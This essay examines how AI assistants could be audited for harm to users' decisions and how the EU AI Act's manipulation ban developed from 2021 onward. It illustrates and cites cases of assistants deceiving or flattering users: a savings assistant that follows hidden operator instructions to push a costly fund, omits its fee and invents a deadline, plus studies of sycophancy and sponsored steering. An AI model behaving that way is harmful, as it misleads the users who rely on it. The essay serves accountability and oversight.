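# Auditing AI Assistants for Harm to Users' Decisions, and What the EU's 2021 AI Proposal Contributes

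## What an audit of an assistant's effect on decisions involves

AI assistants are conversational computer systems, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that people use for information, advice or company. An audit of an assistant is a structured check against a stated criterion, with evidence that someone other than its builders can examine. Auditors can look for many things, from security holes to racial bias. Some look for decision harm, which occurs when an assistant worsens how a person decides or what they decide.

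People already use AI assistants for important decisions. In surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom report using them for financial guidance. The assistants are also now subject to commercial pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets, and the advertisements are most likely to appear when someone asks what to buy, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

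### One purchase, three possible faults

A user of a savings app might ask its built-in assistant where to put money she will not need for many years. The app offers two funds that hold nearly the same shares, but one charges a far higher yearly fee, which comes out of her returns for as long as she stays invested. After chatting with the assistant for ten minutes, she buys the fund with the higher fee.

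Perhaps the assistant misled her. The company behind the app earns more on the expensive fund and gave the assistant hidden instructions to favour it. So the assistant praised the fund's record, left out the fee and falsely said the offer would close on Friday.

She may instead have already chosen the fund because a colleague strongly recommends it, and the assistant called it a thoughtful choice without mentioning the fee. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

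The assistant may also have given her an out-of-date fee without anyone steering or flattering her. The correct fee was on a fact sheet she had open in another window. On her own, she would have used the sheet and bought the cheap fund, but she trusted the assistant. This is over-reliance, which means following an assistant's advice when it is wrong and the user's own judgement would have been better.

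She loses the same amount of money in each case, but an auditor would need different evidence to find out why. The auditor can identify the false deadline by checking the transcript against the fund's terms. Detecting flattery requires comparing conversations, for instance to see whether the assistant praises the cheap fund just as warmly to a user who arrives wanting that one. The auditor can't detect over-reliance from a transcript, because it depends on what she would have done without the assistant.

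Operators can easily steer an assistant's recommendations. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price once the operator's instructions gently favoured it.

The closest evidence on users who bring their own bad plan comes from *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), in which American adults talked to a chatbot about the financial misconception they held most strongly. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the chatbot was instructed to discuss the belief but not correct it, 27.6% of participants became noticeably more convinced, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. When it was instructed to correct the belief, it did so by a wide margin. Flattery may not fully explain why some participants became more convinced.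 When asked directly, GPT-4o wavered between agreeing and disagreeing with several of the misconceptions, so some participants may have received inconsistent answers. The experiment also measured only participants' beliefs and did not track their purchases.

Chatbots' financial advice looks better than it did, at least when no sponsor steers it. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked chatbots from 2023 and 2024 how to invest $10,000. The suggested portfolios had higher fund costs than a plain world index fund, and the chatbots presented them in fairly assertive language, with a disclaimer about 95% of the time. Choukhmane and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.2 on questions written by ordinary people and found that its advice would move most of them closer to textbook practice, with more saving and more money in diversified funds. The unlucky saver is therefore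 an illustration, not the typical user. But no sponsor had added instructions to GPT-5.2 for that study, so its good results cannot be assumed to hold for an app whose owner has added them.

### Kinds of influence and kinds of harm

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities use "persuasion" as the broad term for any influence that aims to shape a belief or an action and that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways that bypass or weaken the person's capacity to reason about the choice. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as the invented Friday deadline does.

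People can be manipulated with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. A savings assistant that brought up real market crashes whenever the user mentioned the cheap fund would be doing much the same, and checking its statements for accuracy would find no errors.

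Manipulation needs to be distinguished from coercion and nudging. Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. If the app froze the user's account until she bought the expensive fund, it would coerce her, though her reasoning would be sound. Nudging changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing what they cost, for example by ticking the expensive fund in advance. The border between nudging and manipulation is unsettled. Changing the default on an organ-donor form greatly raises registrations, and many people regard that as benign, although it works through inertia rather than reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues include default options among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, while some of the same researchers later distinguished nudging from manipulation.

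Intent is harder for an auditor to assess. Many philosophical definitions of manipulation require that the manipulator intends to influence the other person and hides it. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, but warn that a definition without it may count accidental influence as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader. An auditor can test for that, but will sometimes label a clumsy answer manipulative. They also concede that reasons and tricks can be hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, can cite sound medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session.

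These definitions lead to a distinction between two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage done when the influence changes a belief or an action in a way that hurts the person. If the assistant invents the deadline but the user ignores it and buys the cheap fund, she has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. On this account, rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who takes good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal, not knowing about the child's allergy. Similarly, nobody manipulated the saver who trusted an out-of-date fee, so an audit that checked only for manipulation would pass the assistant that cost her money.

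El-Sayed and colleagues nevertheless recommend more attention to process. People widely agree that manipulation is wrong, whereas outcomes vary with the person. Counting calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. Process is also easier to act on because fewer outside causes affect it. They add that manipulation tends to produce bad outcomes, so detecting it should also help detect those outcomes.

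That last argument has since weakened. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people that measured both propensity, which is how often an assistant uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much it changes beliefs or actions compared with a baseline, here reading static information cards. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. An auditor who counts manipulative phrases in a transcript therefore has evidence of process harm but cannot infer from the count how much damage the assistant did.

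### The parts of an audit, and who does it

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines AI auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. The criteria need to be set in advance because an auditor who picks them after reading the chats can pass or fail almost anything. For the savings assistant, one possible criterion is that it states the yearly fee of every fund it recommends, which anyone can check. Another is that its users choose at least as well as people who read only the fact sheet. This is much closer to what matters, the quality of users' decisions, but it is far harder to establish.

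The criterion determines what evidence the auditor needs, and the evidence determines how much access the auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the ability to put questions to a system and see its answers, which specialists call black-box access, as the minimum. An auditor with black-box access could catch the missing fee, but finding the hidden instruction to favour the expensive fund might require looking inside the company.

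Finally, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an external audit must reach a determination, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. By that standard, much of the published work called "auditing" is research. For example, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call their study of shopping advice an audit, but it sets no pass mark. The study still provides evidence that outsiders can examine, and a regulator could set the pass mark.

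Who the auditor is affects how far anyone should believe the result. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, distinguish three arrangements:

| Type of audit | Who carries it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | The organisation that built the system | No independence |
| Commissioned (second-party) | A contractor, such as a consulting company | A client to please |
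| Independent (third-party) | Researchers, journalists, regulators or civil society groups with no contract with the developer | Usually little access |

Hartmann and colleagues use the phrase "audit washing" for the danger that a commissioned auditor lends credibility to a client's product. The worry has precedents outside computing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to audits of companies' environmental and social records, where conflicts of interest can compromise quality.

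Papers on auditing use "third party" in different senses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies "checking their own homework" and call for rigorous third-party audits with deep access to confidential material. Auditors would normally get such access by agreement with the company, and often for a fee, so many of them would count as second parties in the scheme of Hartmann and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and ask for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who change sides, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Access and independence are still hard to combine, because the people who can examine a system most closely tend to have a stake in what they find.

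### Why an assistant is harder to check than a hiring algorithm

Algorithm audits draw heavily on audit studies, which government economists developed to detect racial discrimination in housing. The method transfers well to software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. An auditor submits two applications that differ only in the name and compares the scores. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) explains that this works because such systems give repeatable outputs and an auditor can list the possible outputs.

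An assistant produces open-ended conversation, and its answers to the same question can vary. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the repeated answers differed on whether to call some product the best. The researchers also sent each ChatGPT question through both the public website and the connection that OpenAI sells to software developers, a fraction of a second apart. The websites cited in the two answers overlapped by only 12% on average. An auditor who asked the savings assistant one question through the developers' connection would learn little about what savers see.

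Differences in what users write can lead an assistant to give them different advice. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of diversified stock funds to men than to women. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women had written, and the rest from the model's response to the stated gender. An auditor who writes all the test questions will miss most of a gap like this.

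A wrongful rejection by a credit algorithm can be the entire harm. Bad advice from a savings assistant does no harm until the user acts on it, and she may ignore it or check it against the fact sheet. To show outcome harm, an auditor therefore has to compare the user's choice with the one she would have made without the assistant. The auditor must specify whether she would instead have used the fact sheet, a web search, a human adviser, or no help at all, because the same assistant could look harmful compared with a good adviser but helpful compared with no help.

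An assistant's advice can also get worse during a conversation that starts well. In one case from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a simulated user asked a model to help weigh a dull but stable job against an offer in another city. The model began with a sensible framework and questions about money and reversibility. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the model replied, "Turn down this offer." When challenged, it admitted that it had overstated its certainty. A test of only the first answer would have recorded good advice. Because the user was simulated, the case shows what a model will say under pressure, but not what a person would then do.

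Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, had already described an "evaluation gap", in which most testing covered the model alone and little covered people using it. Cha would close the gap by letting users report harm as they encounter it. This suits the harms Cha has in mind, which people notice and feel bad about, but it works poorly for the savings case, because a user who pays too much for a fund may be content with it for decades.

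What evidence would justify saying that an assistant impairs its users' decisions, and does the law require that evidence? In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI regulation that would ban some manipulative systems. The proposal became the EU's AI Act, which is now in force. Akbulut and colleagues read the Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. On that reading, a transcript full of manipulative techniques would not be enough to show a violation.

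## The Commission's 2021 proposal and its ban on manipulation

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021. The Commission drafts EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend and adopt them. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft as the first attempt by any major economy to write a general legal framework for AI.

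The draft set stricter rules for riskier uses. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) sorts these uses into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices. It listed a larger group of "high-risk" uses, in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and set detailed requirements for their providers. Providers of chatbots and some other systems only had to make clear to people what they were dealing with. For everything else, the Commission encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

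Two of the bans concerned manipulation. The Commission explained them in recitals, the paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and help judges interpret it. In recital 15, the Commission warned that people can misuse AI for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices" that contradict values such as dignity, freedom and democracy. The bans covered only a small part of that problem.

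### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) would have banned any AI system that "deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", and Article 5(1)(b) any system that exploits the vulnerabilities of a specific group "due to their age, physical or mental disability". The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets the Danish government's comments beside the Commission's text, shows that the two bans are otherwise worded almost identically. Each applies only if the system does this "in order to materially distort" a person's behaviour, in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. A company could break either ban by selling, putting into service or using such a system.

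An authority would therefore have had to prove a forbidden means, a purpose, a distortion of behaviour and at least a likely harm.

The two bans cover different means of influence. The Commission did not define "subliminal techniques", but recital 16 mentions components that "individuals cannot perceive". The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require the means to be imperceptible, so it could apply even if the person hears and understands every word the system says.

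The words "in order to" make purpose a condition of the ban, and recital 16 describes systems "intended to distort human behaviour". It also says that nobody may presume this intention if the distortion results from factors outside the system that neither its provider nor its user controls. In the draft, "user" means whoever runs the system professionally, not the person chatting with it. This limit suggests that an authority could sometimes presume intention when the distortion comes from the system itself, but the Commission did not explain when.

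The Commission also left "materially distort" undefined. The phrase already had a meaning in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) points out that, under that directive, a trader materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing a consumer's "ability to make an informed decision", so that the consumer makes a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The Commission's AI ban mentions only behaviour. The words "informed decision" were added to the ban later, although some papers attribute them to the Commission's draft.

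In the memorandum accompanying its draft, the Commission mentioned informed people only when discussing other laws. It wrote that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other manipulation of adults, because those laws guarantee that people are "properly informed" and can freely refuse profiling and similar practices. The passage appears in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

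The wording affects what an auditor must measure. Under the consumer-law definition, the auditor must show that the assistant weakened the buyer's ability to decide and that the buyer therefore chose differently. Under the Commission's wording, the auditor must show that the assistant changed behaviour, and only the word "distort" separates manipulation from good advice. An assistant that gives someone sound reasons to take up running also changes behaviour, and that person may injure a knee while running. Bermúdez and colleagues argue that "distort" must mean more than "change", and they would apply the consumer-law idea to decisions of every kind. This reading is sensible, but the Commission could have stated it in the text.

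In briefings, the Commission gave an example for each ban, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius record both. In the example of a subliminal technique, a system plays an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins to make them drive longer than is healthy and safe, and AI finds the frequency that works best. This meets all four conditions: the drivers can't hear the sound, its purpose is to keep them driving, they drive longer than they otherwise would, and a tired driver may crash.

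The other example is a doll with a built-in voice assistant that encourages a child to take on increasingly dangerous challenges as if they were a game. Margrethe Vestager, then a Commission vice-president, also described such a toy when she presented the draft, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021).

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that these examples "border on the fantastical". That still seems true of the truck, but the doll is easier to imagine now that many people talk to AI assistants every day. The doll example also shows that the draft could cover manipulation through ordinary conversation, though only if the system exploited a vulnerability due to age or disability.

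### The savings assistant under the draft

None of the three versions of the saver's story meets all the conditions of the 2021 draft's ban on manipulation. The assistant followed hidden sales instructions in one version, flattered a choice the saver had already made in another, and gave her an out-of-date fee in the third.

| Condition | Hidden sales instructions | Flattery | Out-of-date fee |
|---|---|---|---|
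| Subliminal technique or listed vulnerability | No: she is an ordinary adult who could read every word | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Purpose of distorting behaviour | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| Material distortion | Yes, if she would have bought the cheap fund | Doubtful: she had already chosen | Her choice changed, but perhaps not through "distortion" |
| Physical or psychological harm | No: she lost money | No: she lost money | No: she lost money |

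The saver never saw the company's instructions, but they influenced her only through replies she could read. If "subliminal" refers to things people cannot perceive, those replies were not subliminal. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would come closer to applying if the company had aimed its assistant at customers in their eighties with failing memories. It would not protect customers who were short of money or new to investing, because the Commission listed only age and disability.

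The instructions would be unusually good evidence of the company's purpose. Without them, an auditor would have to infer that purpose from a pattern of one-sided answers. Even with them, the company could reply that it wanted to sell a fund and did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. The draft does not settle whether intending the sale is enough.

The harm condition excludes all three versions from the ban. A lawyer might argue that serious distress from a large financial loss is psychological harm, but a saver who never notices the higher fee suffers no distress. The Future of Life Institute reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected during the Commission's public consultation that the draft did not cover manipulation that causes economic harm.

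### A ban without a routine check

Mökander and colleagues argue that the Commission was in effect proposing a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under other names. The proposed system had two main parts.

The Commission's proposal required two checks, but only for high-risk systems. The first was conformity assessment, in which the provider checks before sale that a system meets the legal requirements. The second was post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience of the system in use so that it can correct problems quickly. Monitoring would suit harm to users' decisions particularly well, because such harm depends on how people respond to an assistant.

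A system counted as high-risk if it was a product, or part of one, that already needed an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. It also counted as high-risk if it had a listed use in one of eight areas, which included education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

The savings assistant fits neither description. Access to essential services is the nearest area, but the assistant recommends a product and does not decide who may have one. The Commission could later have added uses within the eight areas, but not a new area by itself. The talking doll might have qualified as a toy, if toy law required an outside assessment for it.

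For most high-risk systems, the provider itself would have checked that its quality management, technical documentation and monitoring plan met the requirements or followed an official standard. Independent certifiers, which EU law calls notified bodies, would have had a role mainly in biometric identification, and even there only until standards existed. Because the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that certifiers appointed specifically under the AI law might never be needed.

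This self-assessment is what Hartmann and colleagues call a first-party audit, which has no independence. The rationale for self-assessment in EU product law is that the manufacturer knows the product best. This makes some sense for a machine whose parts can fail, but less for manipulation, because a company would be assessing its own motives and may earn money from the feature that harms customers. Mökander and colleagues supported the draft overall but wanted stronger safeguards for internal checks, and they asked the EU to translate vague concepts into verifiable criteria.

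The proposal regulated ordinary chatbots much more lightly. Pingen (2021) gives chatbots as the example of a limited-risk system, subject only to minimum transparency obligations. Under Article 52, the provider had to design the system so that people would know they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious from the context. An auditor could easily check this, but the savings assistant could disclose that it was an AI and still invent its Friday deadline without breaching Article 52.

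Even this duty raised the question of who counts as the provider, which also affects the ban. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked this about someone using GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI released in 2020, to write posts for Twitter. The Commission had imagined a vendor who builds a chatbot and sells it as a finished product. With a general-purpose model, one company trains the system and another decides what to do with it. In the savings example, the company that trained the model may know nothing about the hidden instructions, and the app's owner may know little about how the model responds to them, so an auditor might need evidence from both.

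The manipulation bans had no assessment procedure of their own. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, would have enforced them with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover. But the draft did not require anyone to check an ordinary assistant for manipulation before or after release. Mökander and colleagues observe that someone has to establish what a system does before anyone can judge whether it is legal. The Commission had designed a procedure for this, but only for high-risk systems.

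The proposal creates no certificate for banned products because they should not be on the market. That reasoning works when a product's purpose makes it plainly illegal, as with a system sold to governments for scoring citizens' trustworthiness. It works less well for a manipulative assistant, which may look exactly like a helpful one until someone studies its conversations, and perhaps its users.

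### The dispute over "subliminal"

Almost everyone who commented on the ban found the word "subliminal" unclear. The Danish government asked for a definition. According to the Future of Life Institute, there was broad agreement on the problem, with many others objecting, including Google and Facebook. Commenters disagreed about the solution. The Danish government wanted to narrow what it called the "very broad categories of practices" in Article 5, while civil society groups thought the ban was already too narrow.

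The Future of Life Institute recommended deleting the word "subliminal" so that the ban would cover any manipulative technique. It noted that an image counts as subliminal only if it appears for less than about 50 milliseconds, whereas people consciously perceive most of what AI systems show them. In its example, a system infers from someone's water bottle that they are thirsty and shows them a Coca-Cola advertisement at that moment. The person may not know why the advertisement appeared, but they can see it, so it is not subliminal.

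This criticism is even stronger for assistants than for advertisements. A chatbot influences people through text they read. A voice assistant could in principle hide a sound in its speech, but it can mislead a user without one, for example by leaving out a fee. Under the ordinary meaning of "subliminal", Article 5(1)(a) would almost never have applied to conversational AI.

Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, try to keep the word "subliminal" useful by interpreting it more broadly. They begin with its usual meaning in psychology, where a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. To identify one, researchers ask people whether they noticed anything, then compare their behaviour with that of people who were not exposed.

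In one experiment, drivers received information about their energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. They drove more economically, including those who reported feeling nothing. But such effects are generally weak and brief. The threshold for noticing a stimulus differs between people and changes with each person's tiredness and attention. An auditor could therefore show that a stimulus was subliminal for certain people in a certain setting, but would struggle to show that it was subliminal in general.

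The narrow meaning also leaves out techniques that worry researchers much more, because it doesn't cover material people can see, such as advertisements and search results. Bermúdez and colleagues cite an experiment in which advertisements matched to people's predicted personalities led to 50% more purchases, although other researchers have questioned its methods. They also cite a 2014 study in which changing the order of search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, while many participants noticed nothing unusual.

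Bermúdez and colleagues propose a broader definition, under which a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware that someone is trying to influence them, of how the influence works, or of how it affects their decisions, values or beliefs. The savings assistant with hidden sales instructions would meet this definition, because the saver does not know that anyone is steering her. The out-of-date fee would not, because nobody aimed to influence her with it. Flattery would count if the company had designed the assistant to flatter people into buying, but perhaps not if it was an accident of training.

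The broad definition fits the law's later drafts better than the Commission's 2021 proposal. Bermúdez and colleagues worked from a version that the Council adopted in 2022. Its recital covered stimuli that people cannot perceive and "other subliminal techniques" that impair their autonomy. The 2021 recital mentioned only components that people cannot perceive. An auditor who relied on the broad definition in 2021 would have argued against the most natural reading of the proposal.

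The definition may also cover too much. Few people can explain how an assistant arrives at a recommendation, so almost any assistant built to persuade could meet the definition because its users do not know how it influences them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the definition covers only methods that predictably leave people unaware, and that the law would still allow subliminal techniques that do not distort behaviour harmfully. This is a fair answer, but it means the law must rely on its other conditions to separate acceptable from illegal influence. They also say that legal scholars, psychologists and philosophers have not yet developed a good account of mental harm.

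### Harm and intent

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the harm condition weakened the ban most. On their reading, the draft allowed a company to manipulate people as long as the manipulation was unlikely to harm an individual physically or psychologically. They also argued that harm often builds up gradually, without any single event crossing a legal threshold. They compared this with the law on domestic abuse, which increasingly considers a pattern of control over time as well as separate assaults.

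The Commission's wording did not exclude gradual harm. An authority could have argued that months of conversation with an assistant were likely to cause psychological harm, even if no single conversation did. Proving this would have been difficult because an auditor would have needed records covering the whole period and a way to separate the assistant's effect from everything else in the person's life. Testing individual answers could not provide either.

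The Future of Life Institute wanted the ban to cover societal harm too, because some manipulation does little damage to each person but a great deal to a society. Its example was Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used Facebook data to target political advertisements. The case is good evidence that companies attempt political manipulation but weaker evidence that they succeed, and the Institute wrote only that the firm had "potentially" swung elections.

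The Institute recognised that "societal harm" could become too broad to manage and suggested limiting it to damage to democracy, the rule of law and equality. Even with that limit, an auditor would have to connect conversations with individuals to an effect on a whole country. If lawmakers had adopted both of the Institute's recommendations, the saver's case would still have failed, because her loss was not physical, psychological or societal. She needed the ban to cover economic harm, as BEUC wanted.

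Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested using a test of what a reasonable person would accept instead. Canadian privacy law has such a test, which lets a company use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The savings assistant's invented deadline would fail this kind of test whether or not anyone lost money. The law would then address process harm, and an auditor could often rely on a transcript. Companies would be less certain in advance about borderline cases, such as an assistant that merely promotes its owner's products enthusiastically.

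The same groups criticized the purpose condition. BEUC wanted to delete "in order to" because an AI system can manipulate people without anyone intending it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that few vendors would admit such an intention. They compared the problem with spying software that companies market to parents for tracking their children. A vendor can likewise sell a general-purpose AI system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation.

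BEUC's objection is persuasive for assistants, because training may produce flattery that nobody intended, and the lack of intent doesn't make the user any better off. But Carroll and colleagues' warning about accidental influence also applies. Without a purpose condition, the law needs some other way to distinguish manipulation from an honest mistake, such as the out-of-date fee. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page shows that lawmakers eventually covered systems with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, and mentioned harm that accumulates over time.

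### Whether the ban was needed

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that the bans added little to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The savings example supports this. When the assistant hides the fee and invents a deadline, it impairs the saver's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to buy something she would otherwise have rejected. The directive calls this material distortion and does not require physical or psychological harm. She would therefore have had a better case in 2021 under the directive, which dates from 2005, than under the proposed AI law.

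The draft went further than the directive in two respects. It covered decisions that have nothing to do with buying, such as whether to leave a job or stop taking a medicine. It also prohibited the sale of manipulative systems, whereas the directive addresses their use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accepted that both were real additions, but thought that the harm condition limited the value of the first and that vendors could evade the second by denying any intent to manipulate.

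Some critics considered the ban unnecessary for nearly the opposite reason. In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (Center for Data Innovation, October 2022), Grady argued that the Commission was responding to an unfounded fear of mind control. The fear goes back to a 1957 hoax in which a marketer claimed to have raised popcorn sales by 57% by flashing a message during a film. A 2004 review found no statistically significant effect from subliminal techniques, and later work suggests that they can at most prompt people to do what they already intended.

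Bermúdez and colleagues agree with Grady about most of this evidence, but they conclude that the law should cover more than hidden stimuli, while Grady concludes that it should not contain the ban at all. The evidence suggests that a ban on subliminal stimuli alone would prevent little harm. However, the studies concern flashes and faint sounds rather than conversations, so they do not show that AI manipulation in general is ineffective.

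Grady also pointed out that EU law already prohibited subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising and, through the Digital Services Act, restricted some manipulative website designs. These rules overlap only partly with the proposed ban. The advertising rule, for example, does not cover a chat about savings or about whether to stop taking a medicine.

Grady's other concern was that the ban would deter useful products. The examples included a smartwatch that motivates people to exercise for longer, a wearable that reduces hunger with vibrations too faint to notice, and therapy that uses subliminal stimuli to bring back memories. The draft would not have banned these products simply for using such techniques, since they would also have had to distort behaviour and be likely to cause harm. But because the key terms were undefined and the fines were so high, a cautious company might still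 have avoided such products, especially the hunger device, which could endanger someone with an eating disorder. Grady's concern was therefore reasonable, even if the list overstated what the law would forbid.

Grady proposed that companies should tell customers when they use subliminal techniques. Systems that materially distort behaviour without such disclosure would count as high-risk and face conformity assessment and post-market monitoring instead of a ban. This would have weakened the prohibition but given auditors more information, because providers would have had to document these systems and monitor their effects. However, the assessments would mostly have been internal, and a company that already hid its sales instructions from customers would have had to declare its own assistant high-risk.

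## What the ban requires an auditor to show since it became law

The ban on manipulation remained in the law after three years of negotiation, but much of the Commission's wording changed. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The final ban covers manipulation that people can see, even if nobody intended it, and it extends to financial loss. It also requires more proof about the user's decision than the proposal did.

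### Three changes of wording

The Council made the first change in its 2022 version, which replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. Under that wording, an authority could prove either the purpose or the result. This matters to an auditor because comparing groups of users can reveal results, while evidence of purpose is usually held inside the company.

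The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the new wording and tries to make its terms more precise. Parliament kept "subliminal techniques" but added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so the ban could now cover text that a user reads on a screen. It also replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm" and added the consumer-law test of whether a person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

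That test gives the auditor two more things to prove: the impairment itself, and a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

Article 5 leaves out two of Parliament's proposals. One would have exempted subliminal techniques used in approved therapy with the patient's consent, and lawmakers moved a looser version of it to recital 29. The other would have protected people from systems that exploit their "known or predicted personality traits".

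The final Article 5(1)(a) otherwise follows Parliament's version closely. It bans selling, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm to them or others.

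Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, now covers those due to "a specific social or economic situation" as well as those due to age or disability. It has the same conditions on distortion and harm but does not mention informed decisions. The Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already limit a person's capacity to make such decisions. An auditor therefore has less to prove when an assistant exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people in extreme poverty.

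### How the Commission reads the ban

The most detailed official interpretation of the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. It said in a covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), that it would formally adopt the guidelines once translations were ready and that they would apply only from then. The translations have been available since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the ban means.

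In its February 2025 text, the European Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover any technique that "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The ban can therefore apply even if nobody at the company meant to manipulate users, although the word seems to require intent. An assistant may learn such techniques from its training data, a possibility for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. It may also learn them when people rate its answers during training, because an answer that manipulates the rater can earn a better rating. The Commission's reading largely avoids the problem Carroll and colleagues raise of how to measure intent in a machine.

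The Commission says a system falls outside the ban if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A system that simply gets facts wrong may also fall outside it, provided that the company has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and that the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

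There is no fixed threshold for how often a pattern must recur before it stops being incidental, so an auditor should repeat test conversations many times. If the assistant invents a deadline once, it may be a mistake, but the same deadline in every third conversation about the expensive fund is hard to explain as a mistake. The company's precautions also count as evidence, but an auditor can examine them only with the company's cooperation or an authority's help.

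The Commission's account of "subliminal" is close to the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed. The Commission includes misdirection as an example, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. An assistant that talked at length about a fund's past returns to keep users from noticing the fee might qualify. For most assistants, though, it will be easier to prove that a technique is deceptive than that it is subliminal.

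### The chatbot examples

Several of the European Commission's examples concern chatbots. In one, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The Commission would apply the ban even though the company intended none of this, because it took no appropriate precautions. In other examples, one chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam, and another offers fraudulent products.

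According to the Commission, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban. Its users may feel some discomfort and stress, but these are temporary, and the health benefits outweigh them. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on harm as well as on the technique.

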